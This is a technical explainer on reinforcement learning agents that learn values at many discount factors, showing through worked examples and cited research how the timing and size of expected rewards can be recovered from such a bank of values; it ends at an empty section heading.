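# Reading when an agent expects reward from its values at many discount factors

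## What is a bank of values at many discount factors?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward how to act. Most such agents estimate how much reward lies ahead, counting a reward for less the longer they must wait for it. The discount factor is the number that sets how much less. Agents ordinarily learn with one discount factor. An agent that learns the same estimate at several discount factors at once has a bank of values. A single estimate mixes how much reward is coming with when it will come, but a bank can, in principle, separate the two.

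### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent is in some state (such as a square on a board or a set of sensor readings), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward is a number, which may be zero or negative. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, written π. Both the policy and the world's response can involve chance.

From any moment on, the agent will collect a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the one that its very next action brings. The return adds them up, weighting each by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power of the delay:

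G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

When γ is close to 0, almost nothing counts except the next reward, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly in full. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that discounting also keeps the sum finite, even when the task never ends, if the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The value of a state is the average return that follows from it if the agent follows its policy.

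For example, suppose an agent's policy is to walk forward through three rooms in a row, A, B and C, with an exit after C. Leaving A gives a reward of 2, leaving B gives 0 and leaving C gives 10. At γ = 0.9, room C has value 10, room B has 0.9 × 10 = 9, and room A has 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1. At γ = 0.5, the values of C, B and A are 10, 5 and 4.5. Room A is therefore the most valuable room at γ = 0.9 and the least valuable at γ = 0.5, even though the rewards and the policy are the same.

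Each of those values came from the value of the next room, and temporal-difference (TD) learning exploits exactly this. The agent does not know the payments in advance. It starts with a guess V(s) for every state s, and after each step it moves the guess part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted guess for the next state s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracket is the TD error, and the step size α sets how much of the error to correct at once. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every guess starting at zero, the guesses for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 5 after one walk down the corridor. They are 1.5, 2.25 and 7.5 after a second walk, and 2.76, 4.5 and 8.75 after a third. The reward of 10 at the far end doesn't raise the guess for A until the third walk, because its effect moves back only one room per walk. With more walks the guesses settle at 10.1, 9 and 10.

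### How far ahead a value reaches

If a reward of 1 arrives at every step forever, the value at discount factor γ is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This number is called the effective horizon, and it roughly measures how many steps ahead the value reaches.

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) points out that discounting can also be treated as a constant chance of 1−γ, at every step, that everything stops and no more reward comes. The weight γᵏ is then the probability that the agent is still there to collect a reward at delay k. *Gamma-Nets* (Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues, 2020) notes that 1/(1−γ) is then the number of steps the agent can expect before the end.

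| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward at delay 10 | Value of room A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 10.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 11.8 |

A reward's weight shrinks gradually with delay and does not drop to zero at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward at delay 100 still carries about 37% of its full weight, and rewards well beyond that contribute something.

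Equal increases in γ do not lengthen the horizon equally. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lengthens it only from 1.1 steps to 1.25, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it from 50 to 100. Spacing out the horizons is therefore a better way to choose a set of discounts than spacing out the γs. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) does this with nine discounts from 0.5 to 0.998, whose horizons double from 2 steps up to 512. It adds a tenth at γ = 1, meaning no discounting, which is safe there because every episode ends.

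### Three ways to build a bank

The bank of a state is the list of its values at discount factors γ₁, γ₂, …, γ_K, all for the same reward signal and policy. For room A, the values at discount factors 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 are 2, 4.5, 10.1 and 11.8.

Such a list costs less than one might think. The TD update needs a state, a reward and a next state, and none of these depends on γ. One walk down the corridor can therefore train every value in the bank, and what grows with the number of discounts is arithmetic and memory. Long horizons carry no surcharge either. White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, stresses that the computation behind a TD update is the same however far ahead the prediction reaches, so a value with a horizon of 512 steps takes no more work per step than one with a horizon of 2. (It may well need more experience before it is accurate, which is a different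 matter.)

The simplest way to build a bank is to give each discount factor a separate learner, with its own table of values or set of weights. Samiei and colleagues do this with ten tables for ten discount factors. An error in one table doesn't spread to the others, but the agent has to store ten tables instead of one.

In a deep network, the learners can share most of the network. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) used one network to turn the screen of a video game into an internal description of the state, and attached a small output layer, or head, for each discount. A head does little more than take a weighted sum of the shared description, so adding discounts takes little extra computation. But the values are no longer independent, because anything important missing from the shared description is missing at every discount.

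The remaining option is to give the network γ as an input along with the state. At each step, Sherstan and colleagues pick a few discounts, compute the TD error for each and train a single network on all of them. The trained network returns a value for any γ between 0 and 1, including discounts it wasn't trained on, though its accuracy for those has to be checked separately.

### What stays fixed and what can change

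Only the discount factor γ may vary within a bank. This rule is easy to break because the best course of action depends on γ.

Samiei and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two branches at a fork. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its value at discount factor γ is 50γ − 50γ². This is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9. An agent that maximises value therefore goes right at γ = 0.5 and left at the other two discount factors. If each value in the set assumes the best choice at its own discount factor, the three values at the fork are 10, 12.5 and 10. Neither branch produces that list, because the left gives 10 every time and the right gives 4.5, 12.5 and 4.5. Someone who read the three numbers as a description of one future would be mixing values from two different branches.

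Some agents with many discounts do learn in this way. In *Q(γ_H)*, Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026) train a shared network with three heads, at discounts 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The update for each head assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest value under that head. The heads can therefore end up evaluating different policies, and then they are not a bank in the sense used here. This may do no harm in *Q(γ_H)*, where the heads are blended to choose good actions, with more weight given to long horizons where one action clearly stands out. In the agent of Samiei and colleagues, by contrast, all ten learners evaluate the policy the agent follows, though that policy keeps shifting while the agent learns, so the values may lag behind it.

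The reward signal must likewise be the same across the bank, but it need not be a reward, because the TD update doesn't require r to be something worth having. If r is the reading of a light sensor, the value predicts how much light the sensor will pick up, with later light counting for less. Sutton and colleagues call such a prediction a general value function. In its simple form, it is defined by a policy, a signal to predict and a discount. They also allow the discount to change with the state. For example, if the signal is 1 at every step, and γ is 1 until a robot's front sensor registers a nearby wall and 0 from then on, the value of driving forward is the number of steps left before the robot reaches the wall.

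### Where the idea came from

The idea comes partly from research on impulsive choice. People and animals seem to discount rewards roughly hyperbolically, rather than by the fixed percentage per unit of time that a single γ implies. They give a reward at delay t a weight of about 1/(1 + kt), for some constant k, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed how a group of ordinary learners could produce this pattern. Its simulated agent consists of many small learners, or "µAgents", each with its own values and a discount factor drawn at random between 0 and 1. The learners vote on what to do. Each learner discounts by a fixed percentage per unit of time, but the agent's choices are very nearly hyperbolic because the average of γᵗ over all discount factors from 0 to 1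 is exactly 1/(1 + t).

Kurth-Nelson and Redish also ran the experiment with all the learners contributing to one shared set of values. The agent still discounted hyperbolically over a single transition, but not over a chain of ten short states, because the averaging now took place at every step and the average discount is one half. A reward ten steps away then keeps about a thousandth of its weight, compared with an eleventh if the learners had separate values. This control matters for reading timing from such an agent because pooling the values at each step removes the differences between the learners and makes the agent behave as if it had a single discount.

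The idea also comes from robotics. Sutton and colleagues designed the Horde architecture to represent a robot's knowledge of its surroundings as a large number of general value functions. A separate learner, or "demon", learns each function, and all the demons learn at the same time from a single stream of experience. They can differ in any respect, including policy. In one test, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor's reading. A bank of values is a much narrower case, in which the demons differ only in γ.

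Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) built many such banks on a robot in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*. "Nexting" is a psychologists' word for the way people continually predict what is about to happen to them, such as the next note of a tune. The robot followed the wall of a small pen under a fixed policy, with a random action one time in twenty. It predicted 53 sensor readings and 487 features computed from the sensors, each at discounts 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875. At ten steps per second, these discounts correspond to horizons of roughly 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. That makes 2,160 predictions, or 540 banks of four values each, all under one policy.

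A laptop updated all the predictions in 55 milliseconds, within the 100 milliseconds allowed for each step, and accuracy improved most in the first half hour. A lamp stood at one edge of the pen. On each lap, the 8-second prediction for a light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before the robot returned to the dark. By the 2014 journal version, the number of predictions had risen to six thousand, still updated ten times a second, according to its abstract.

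Modayil and colleagues judged each prediction separately, against the discounted sum of light that the sensor went on to record. A rising 8-second value indicates more light ahead, but a bright lamp some way off and a dim one close by could raise it equally. The readout uses all the values in a bank together to work out when the agent expects its reward. In room A of the corridor, this means inferring from the values 2, 4.5, 10.1 and 11.8, with no other knowledge of the rooms, that the agent expects a reward of 2 now, nothing at the next step and 10 at the step after.

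## What does a single discounted value hide?

Suppose an agent expects exactly one reward, of size R, after t steps. At discount factor γ, the value of its current state is

V = R γᵗ

The agent stores the value V, but not the reward R or the time t until it arrives, so a small reward soon and a large reward later can have the same V. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 after 2 steps and a reward of 2.32 after 10 steps both have a value of 0.81.

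### One number, many futures

For any delay t, a reward of V/γᵗ received after t steps has value V. At γ = 0.9, a value of 0.81 could come from a reward of 0.81 received immediately, 6.7 received after 20 steps or 157 received after 50. All such combinations lie on one curve, along which the reward grows by about 11% (a factor of 1/0.9) for each extra step of delay.

*Why wait?* (2026), which treats decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning together, describes the trade-off in terms of rates. If a reward grows with waiting faster than the agent discounts it, its value rises with delay, and if it grows more slowly, its value falls. Along the curve the two rates match exactly, so the value carries no trace of the delay. But they match at only one discount factor. At γ = 0.5 a reward has to double with every step to keep its value, and at γ = 0.99 it has to grow by only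 1%. The two rewards that tie at γ = 0.9 therefore come apart at any other discount:

| γ | Value of 1 after 2 steps | Value of 2.32 after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0023 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.10 |

An agent that has learned only the middle row can't work out the other two. This limits the agent as well as anyone studying it, because it can't become more or less patient without learning new values. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) gives an advantage of estimating reward as a function of future time instead of as a single number per state: the agent can change its planning horizon as it goes.

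### Two discounts are enough for one reward

Now suppose the agent has learned two values for the same state, V₁ at discount factor γ₁ and V₂ at γ₂. If there is a single reward at a fixed delay, then V₁ = Rγ₁ᵗ and V₂ = Rγ₂ᵗ. Dividing one by the other removes R:

V₁ / V₂ = (γ₁ / γ₂)ᵗ

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the delay:

t = ln(V₁ / V₂) / ln(γ₁ / γ₂)

The size then follows from R = V₁ / γ₁ᵗ.

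With discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, the calculation gives the correct time t and size R for both rewards. The denominator is ln 1.8, or 0.588. For the nearer reward, the ratio of values is 0.81/0.25 = 3.24. Its logarithm is 1.176, so t = 1.176/0.588 = 2 and R = 0.81/0.9² = 1. For the farther reward, the ratio is 0.8089/0.002266, or about 357. Its logarithm is 5.878, so t = 10 and R = 0.8089/0.9¹⁰ = 2.32.

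The formula works because the size of the reward multiplies both values equally and cancels, whereas each step of delay shrinks the value at 0.5 more than the value at 0.9. Two different single rewards can have the same value at no more than one discount factor. In one fork that Samiei and colleagues describe, the left branch gives 10 immediately and the right branch gives 200 after four steps. The two branches have equal values only at γ ≈ 0.47. The left branch is worth more at lower discount factors, and the right branch is worth more at higher ones.

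### Two rewards and a misleading average

Suppose instead that the agent will collect both rewards from the table, 1 after 2 steps and 2.32 after 10. Its values are now the sums of the columns, 0.252 at γ = 0.5 and 1.619 at γ = 0.9. From these values, the formula gives a single reward of 2.26 after 3.2 steps. But the agent receives no reward at step 3, and it will collect 3.32 in total.

The answer also changes with the choice of discounts. The values at 0.9 and 0.99 give a reward of 3.29 after 6.7 steps. Both delays are a kind of average, with each reward's delay weighted by its share of the discounted value. At γ = 0.5, the nearer reward makes up 99% of the value and the average delay is 2.1 steps. At γ = 0.9, the shares are equal and the average is 6.0. At γ = 0.99, the farther reward makes up about two thirds of the value and the average is 7.5. The formula gives a delay between the averages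 at the two discounts used. So an agent's delay can seem to lengthen just because someone computed it from a different pair of discounts.

The same problem arises with a single reward if its delay is uncertain. Suppose a reward of 1 comes after 2 steps half the time and after 10 steps the other half. A value is an average over possible outcomes, so the agent's values are the same as if it were certain to receive a reward of 0.5 after 2 steps and another 0.5 after 10. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, the formula gives a delay of 2.6 steps, although the reward always comes after either 2 or 10.

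Losses can make the result even stranger. In the other fork from Samiei and colleagues, the right branch (0, then 50, then −50) is worth 4.5 at both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The ratio of the two values is 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the formula gives a reward of 4.5 with no delay. With the values at 0.5 and 0.9, which are 12.5 and 4.5, it puts the reward 1.7 steps in the past. A negative delay is at least a sign that something is wrong, whereas an answer like 3.2 steps looks reasonable.

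A third discount lets us check whether the agent expects a single reward at a fixed delay. If it does, every pair of discounts gives the same t. The pairs above give 3.2 and 6.7, so if the agent's values are accurate, it can't be expecting a single reward at a fixed delay.

### What each further discount can settle

Each value in a bank gives one equation relating the expected rewards at different delays. The number of equations an observer needs depends on what the observer already knows. If rewards can come only at certain known delays, only their sizes are unknown, and each additional discount lets the observer find one more size. An observer who knew that the corridor had three rooms could calculate its three rewards from any three of room A's four values and use the fourth as a check.

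When the delays are unknown too, each reward has two unknowns, its size and its delay, so values at 2n discounts determine n rewards. With fewer, quite different futures can have identical values. In the fork with the loss, the right branch is worth 10 at γ ≈ 0.28 and at γ ≈ 0.72, the same as the left branch's immediate reward. An agent with only those two discounts would have the same values for both branches. A third value at γ = 0.5 would separate them, because there the right branch is worth 12.5.

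This counting assumes exact values. Even with exact values, if a reward might come at any of the next hundred steps, there are a hundred unknown reward sizes, and recovering them from a handful of discount factors requires additional assumptions about the likely reward profile.

### A test on a simulated track

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested whether a simple learner could find the time of a reward from the values alone. Their simulated agent moves along a track of 15 states and meets one reward on the way. For each episode, the simulation picks the reward's size, from 1 to 10, and its time, from 1 to 15, and keeps both fixed throughout. The agent learns the value of the first state from scratch by TD learning, with a separate table for each discount factor (0.6, 0.9 and 0.99).

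A second learner, the decoder, then predicts the time of the reward from only the learned values of the first state. It is a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units and 15 possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. It trains for 2,000 episodes on a signal that marks each answer right or wrong.

Masset and colleagues always gave the decoder three values, so an agent with more discounts doesn't do better just because its decoder has more numbers to work with. For the one-discount condition, they used three learners with the same discount and took the best result from three such sets, at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. They chose the two-discount result in the same way.

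The simulation also needs noise, because without it a decoder could do well by memorising values. Whole-number sizes and delays give only 150 combinations, and most of them have slightly different values even at a single discount. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after 2 steps is worth 0.810 and a reward of 4 after 15 steps is worth 0.824. A precise enough decoder could learn which value goes with which delay without any general way of telling size from delay. To prevent this, each episode uses a new step size for the TD updates, drawn from a normal distribution around 0.1, and a new number of updates, between 59 and 99. The same reward at the same delay then produces somewhat different values each time, so the decoder can't rely on memorised values.

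With this noise, a decoder given values at only one discount could not reliably distinguish a small, early reward from a large, late one, but with several discounts it could identify the reward's time whatever its size. In the 2023 preprint, Masset and colleagues add that precision generally depends on how many discounts the agent has. The published paper shows the accuracies for one, two and three discounts as a bar chart. Its text reports that the decoder identified the correct time in 82% of episodes, give or take 5 points, in a harder variant where each learner's estimate of the next state's value is 90% its own and 10% the average of all three. In a related simulation on a longer track, Masset and colleagues replaced each learner's own estimate entirely with the average, and the timing could no longer be read. This agrees with what Kurth-Nelson and Redish found when their small learners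 shared one set of values.

On tracks with two rewards, where the decoder had to identify both times, it was more accurate with five discounts than with three. The counting above gives a reason to expect this, since two sizes and two delays make four unknowns, one more than three values can generally determine. But with so few possible sizes and times, three exact values might still be enough to tell most cases apart, so the counting doesn't prove that more are needed.

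The simulation is good evidence that the values contain timing information and that a modest network can extract it. But the decoder was trained on thousands of tracks with known answers, and in the main test every track had exactly one reward. That training didn't cover other patterns of reward, so the decoder's success doesn't show that it would work for an agent whose rewards come in an unknown pattern.

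### Reading an agent's critic

Many agents have a critic, a part of the network that estimates value to guide the training of the policy. The critic usually has one discount factor, so someone who looks at its output to learn what the agent expects can't tell a small reward soon from a larger one later.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate what a single discounted value hides with a drone that can fly up or down. The lower path has four coins worth 1 point each, which the drone collects at delays of 1 to 4 steps. The upper path has a treasure chest worth 4 points, at a delay of 4. At γ = 0.95 the lower path is worth 3.52 and the upper 3.26. The undiscounted totals are equal, so the whole difference comes from timing, but an observer who sees only these two values might conclude that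 the lower path holds slightly more reward. Towers and colleagues point out that one can add up the separate rewards to get the value but can't recover them from it. Values at γ = 0.5 would have made the contrast plain, with 0.94 for the coins and 0.25 for the chest.

Changes in value are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a critic's value at γ = 0.9 rises from 0.43 to 0.81. A reward of 1 may have moved from 8 steps away to 2. Alternatively, a reward 2 steps away may have grown from 0.53 to 1, or a reward of 1 at that distance may have gone from a 53% chance to a certainty. If the agent is still learning, the value may also rise because the critic is correcting an underestimate. A second value at γ = 0.5 distinguishes the first case from the next two. It rises 64-fold in the first case, from 0.004 to 0.25, but only from 0.13 to 0.25 in the other two, the same proportion as the value at γ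 = 0.9. Changing a reward's size or probability scales the values at all discount factors equally, so comparing them doesn't show which of the two changed.

As an agent walks towards a single expected reward, its value grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step, even though the agent has learned nothing new. In the running example, the value rises from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1. An observer who follows the critic through an episode can allow for this, because the TD error measures the unexpected part of the change. But the observer can't tell from a positive error whether the agent now expects more reward, sooner reward or more certain reward.

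A value near zero is also hard to interpret. At γ = 0.99, the branch that gives a reward of 50 and then a reward of −50 is worth about 0.5, hardly different from a branch where almost nothing happens. Saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most affect a network's output, can be applied to a critic, but they don't help much because, as Towers and colleagues note, each map covers all future rewards at once. If a map highlights a door, the door may matter for a reward at the next step or a hundred steps later.

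## How are reward times recovered from the whole bank?

The ratio of two values gives the right delay only if the agent expects a single reward at a fixed time. To handle any pattern of rewards, one can treat the bank as a few samples from a function V(γ), the value of one state at every discount factor from 0 to 1. Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020) showed in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that this function determines the whole reward profile, and they tried several ways of calculating the profile from a finite bank.

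### Value as a power series

The value of a state is an average over everything that might happen from there under the agent's policy:

V(γ) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The rewards differ from one run to the next, but γ² is the same number on every run. Averaging γ²r₂ therefore gives the same result as averaging r₂ first and multiplying by γ² afterwards. Doing this for every term, and writing xₜ for the average reward at step t, gives

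V(γ) = x₀ + x₁γ + x₂γ² + x₃γ³ + …

This is a power series in γ, and its coefficients x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the reward profile. For room A of the corridor, the series is 2 + 10γ². This form requires a constant γ. If the discount changes with the state, as Sutton and colleagues allow, the weight on a reward depends on the route the agent takes, so we can't move it outside the average.

The values of a power series determine its coefficients. At γ = 0 every term except the first vanishes, so V(0) is x₀. Subtracting x₀, dividing by γ and letting γ shrink towards 0 gives x₁, and repeating the procedure gives x₂ and the later coefficients. In room A, (V − 2)/γ is 10γ, which shrinks to 0, so x₁ = 0. Dividing by γ once more leaves 10, which is x₂. Two different profiles therefore can't have the same value at every discount, and if the rewards are bounded, they can't even agree at every discount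 between 0.90 and 0.91.

Engineers call this construction the z-transform, which turns a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … into the function x₀ + x₁z⁻¹ + x₂z⁻² + …. Setting z = 1/γ gives V(γ). In continuous time the sum becomes an integral, and γᵗ can be written as e^(−st), where s = −ln γ is the rate at which rewards lose weight. This rate is 0.69 per step at γ = 0.5, 0.105 at γ = 0.9 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99. The value, as a function of s, is then the Laplace transform of the reward profile. *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (2022) states the matching uniqueness result, that knowing the transform exactly at every real s ≥ 0 determines the original function at every time.

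Recognizing these transforms helps because mathematicians have long known how to invert both. One standard method doesn't work here because it needs values at complex numbers z on a circle, and a bank has values only at real discounts between 0 and 1. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* points out that the timeline computed by inverting a set of exponentially weighted signals is easier to use than the signals but carries no more information.

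### A full inversion by hand

A real bank has a finite number of values, so the calculation needs a last step T after which it assumes no reward. Each value is then a weighted sum of T + 1 unknowns, and the whole bank gives the matrix equation

V = L x

Here V is the list of values, x is the reward profile, and L is the discount matrix. Each row of L contains the weights on rewards at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on for one discount factor γᵢ, so its entry for step t is γᵢᵗ.

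Suppose an agent expects nothing now, a reward of 1 at the next step and 2 at the step after. Its values at discounts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 1.00, 1.68 and 2.52. An observer who has only these values, and who assumes that no reward comes after step 2, can write three equations:

1.00 = x₀ + 0.5 x₁ + 0.25 x₂

1.68 = x₀ + 0.7 x₁ + 0.49 x₂

2.52 = x₀ + 0.9 x₁ + 0.81 x₂

Subtracting neighbouring equations removes x₀. Dividing each difference by the gap between its two discounts, 0.2, gives

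(1.68 − 1.00) / 0.2 = 3.4 = x₁ + 1.2 x₂

(2.52 − 1.68) / 0.2 = 4.2 = x₁ + 1.6 x₂

Subtracting again removes x₁ and leaves 0.8 = 0.4x₂, so x₂ = 2. Then x₁ = 3.4 − 1.2 × 2 = 1, and x₀ = 1.00 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. The observer has recovered the profile (0, 1, 2). Mathematicians call these quotients divided differences. They measure how steeply the value rises with γ and how quickly that steepness changes.

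The same steps, carried out with symbols in place of the three values, give fixed formulas:

x₀ = 7.875 V₁ − 11.25 V₂ + 4.375 V₃

x₁ = −20 V₁ + 35 V₂ − 15 V₃

x₂ = 12.5 V₁ − 25 V₂ + 12.5 V₃

These nine weights form the inverse of L, which exists whenever there are as many different discounts as steps. They depend only on the discounts, so they work for any state of any agent with this bank, provided the rewards stop by step 2. A calculation whose outputs are all weighted sums of the values is called a linear decoder, and this one needs no training. But its weights are large and of opposite sign, so an error of 0.01 in the middle value shifts the estimate of x₁ by 0.35.

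Once the observer has the profile, values at other discounts follow without any more learning. Here the value at γ = 0.8 is 0.8 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.08, and the undiscounted total is 3. Tano and colleagues used this in a simulation in which the task suddenly became shorter and a late reward disappeared. Their agent could correct its estimates at once by adding up the recovered rewards only as far as the new last step, while an agent with a different kind of value code had to learn its estimates again. (The agent does have to know the new length.)

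The recovered profile can be wrong if T is too small. Suppose the true profile is (0, 1, 0, 2), with the larger reward at step 3, but the observer assumes that no reward comes after step 2. The three values are 0.75, 1.386 and 2.358, and the formulas turn them into the profile (0.63, −1.86, 4.2), which fits all three values exactly but is wrong at every step.

When there are fewer discounts than steps, more than one profile can fit the values, so a decoder also needs a rule for choosing among them. For example, without the value at γ = 0.7, the profiles (0, 1, 2) and (0.225, 0.3, 2.5) fit the other two values equally well.

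### Regularized inversion

The decoder that Tano and colleagues relied on chooses the profile x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖L x − V‖² + α² ‖x‖²

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first term measures how badly the profile fits the values, and the second penalises profiles with large entries. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Among profiles that fit equally well, this method, called Tikhonov regularization, gives the smallest. In the example with only two discounts, a very weak penalty gives (−0.09, 1.27, 1.81).

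Tano and colleagues computed the answer with a singular value decomposition, which breaks L into patterns. Each pattern has three parts: a profile vᵢ over the steps, a list uᵢ over the discounts, and a positive number σᵢ, the singular value. If the agent's reward profile is vᵢ, its values are σᵢ times uᵢ. Since vᵢ and uᵢ both have length 1, when σᵢ is small, even a substantial change to the profile in the direction of vᵢ barely changes the values.

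To invert L, the decoder measures how much of each uᵢ the values contain, divides by σᵢ, multiplies by vᵢ and adds up the results. The penalty changes one thing, which is that each term also gets a filter factor:

x = Σᵢ [ σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + α²) ] · (uᵢ · V / σᵢ) · vᵢ

The factor is close to 1 when σᵢ is much larger than α, exactly one half when they are equal, and close to 0 when σᵢ is much smaller. The three-discount example has these singular values:

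| Singular value σ | Division by σ multiplies by | Filter factor at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.32 | 0.43 | 0.998 |
| 0.38 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| 0.018 | 55 | 0.03 |

The profile in the last row is roughly (0.26, −0.79, 0.56), which means more reward at steps 0 and 2 and less at step 1. Adding it to the agent's true profile would change each of the three values by at most about 0.015. Plain inversion has to multiply these small changes by 55, along with any error in the values. With α = 0.1, the multiplier drops to 1.8.

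The decoder's answer is now distorted even when the values are exact. At α = 0.1, it turns 1.00, 1.68 and 2.52 into the profile (−0.01, 1.22, 1.74) instead of (0, 1, 2). Some of the later reward has moved to the earlier step, and the total has fallen slightly. But an error of 0.01 in the middle value now shifts each entry by at most 0.012.

Tano and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off on a longer profile, with single rewards at steps 1 and 8 and no others, so the noiseless values are V(γ) = γ + γ⁸. At α = 0 the decoder recovers both rewards exactly. At α = 0.0001 the recovered rewards are lower and spread over neighbouring steps. The distortion grows in proportion to the delay, so the reward at step 8 is distorted much more than the one at step 1. Even this small α has an effect because, with this many steps, the smallest singular values are far smaller than α. Tano and colleagues explain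 that patterns with small singular values tend to sit at long delays, so the penalty removes mostly late rewards. A low, broad bump late in a recovered profile could therefore mean either that the agent expects a modest reward at an uncertain time or that the decoder has flattened a large reward at a definite time.

The user of the decoder must also choose α, the discounts and, in continuous time, the length of the time steps. Masset and colleagues choose α by finding where the singular values drop from large to negligible. They prefer the gradual filter to deleting the patterns below that point because they consider it more robust. Tano and colleagues generally got better results with evenly spaced values of 1/ln γ, which amounts to evenly spaced time horizons. In continuous time, the task doesn't determine the step length. Tano and colleagues found that steps shorter than the task's own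 can help by smoothing the profile, but the best α then changes with the step length.

### Post's formula

An older method needs no matrix. The mathematician Emil Post published a formula in 1930 for inverting the Laplace transform from its derivatives. Writing F(s) for the value as a function of s = −ln γ, it estimates the reward at delay τ as

x̃(τ) = [ (−1)ᵏ / k! ] · sᵏ⁺¹ · F⁽ᵏ⁾(s), with s = k/τ

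Here k is a whole number that the user chooses, and F⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative of F with respect to s.

A reward of 1 at delay t contributes e^(−st) to the value, and each differentiation with respect to s multiplies that by −t. After k differentiations, the contribution is tᵏe^(−st), apart from the sign. For a fixed s, this is small at short delays because of tᵏ, small at long delays because of the exponential, and largest at t = k/s. The k-th derivative at s therefore depends mainly on rewards at delays near k/s. The other factors in the formula scale this weighting so that its area is 1, so the estimate is a weighted average of the reward profile around τ = k/s.

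The window has a standard deviation of τ√(k+1)/k. At k = 8 this is 3.75 steps for a delay of 10 and 7.5 steps for a delay of 20, so the blur grows in proportion to the delay, much as it does with regularization. A larger k narrows the window, and *Cognitive computation using neural representations of time and space in the Laplace domain* (2020) cites Post's proof that the estimate becomes exact as k approaches infinity. But the window narrows slowly, and reducing its standard deviation to 10% of the delay takes a k of about 100.

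A bank holds values only at separate discounts, so the user has to approximate the derivative F⁽ᵏ⁾ by taking differences between neighbouring values, then differences of those differences, for k rounds. The inversion by hand took differences twice. Each round magnifies errors in the values, and Tano and colleagues found the method very sensitive to noise. The formula also relies on short horizons. To estimate the reward at delay 10 with k = 8, it uses discounts around γ = 0.45, where a reward at that delay keeps only 0.03% of its weight.

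Shankar and Howard (2012), in *Optimally fuzzy temporal memory*, used Post's formula to reconstruct the past. In their memory model, each node in a column adds up an incoming signal while its stored total decays at its own rate s. An input from t seconds ago has weight e^(−st), the same weight that a reward t seconds ahead has in a value. The column therefore holds the Laplace transform of the signal's history, and a second column applies Post's formula to estimate the history itself. In one demonstration, the signal had been briefly active about 7 and 23 time units earlier, and the reconstruction showed two peaks.

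Shankar and Howard regard the blur as an advantage. An event from 100 seconds ago seldom needs to be timed as precisely as one from 10 seconds ago, and windows that widen with age let a few nodes cover a very long past. They calculated that, for signals with very long-range correlations, an idealised memory of this kind with 100 nodes would keep 28% of the information useful for prediction, compared with 4.5% for a memory that stores the last 100 inputs exactly. The blur is therefore useful when storage is limited, but it is a drawback for an observer who wants to know whether an agent expects a reward at step 20 or step 25, since the two are indistinguishable at k = 8.

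*Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) builds the same two stages into an agent's network. A recurrent layer computes the approximate Laplace transform, and an ordinary layer, whose weights are calculated, not trained, applies Post's formula. The agent again uses the result to remember the past. The mathematics is the same for past and future, but a memory computes its transform directly from inputs, whereas an agent has to learn the values in a bank, and any learning error carries over into the differences between them.

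### A trained filter

Tano and colleagues also tried learning the weights. They slid a short list of weights along the bank. At each position, they multiplied each weight by the value under it and summed the products to get one entry of the profile. They adjusted the weights to reduce the squared error on examples with known reward profiles.

A single short list of weights can serve for all delays because the value of one reward depends only on the product of s and the reward's delay. If we plot the values against the logarithm of s, a later reward gives the same curve shifted sideways, so we can slide the weights that detect a reward at one delay along the axis to detect it at another. Tano and colleagues found that sliding the weights along γ itself also worked reasonably well, although the shift is not exact there.

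Training worked much better when the filter started from a smoothed version of the weights in Post's formula than from random weights. Good results also required smoothing the values first and using a filter about a tenth as long as the bank. The filter can't produce output where it would extend past the end of the bank, so both ends of the profile are lost. The results were reasonable, but Tano and colleagues judged that the singular value decomposition was more reliable and took less computation, and they used it for every recovered profile in their paper. The trained filter also needs examples with known answers, as did the decoder that Masset and colleagues trained on simulated tracks.

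### Turning the profile into probabilities

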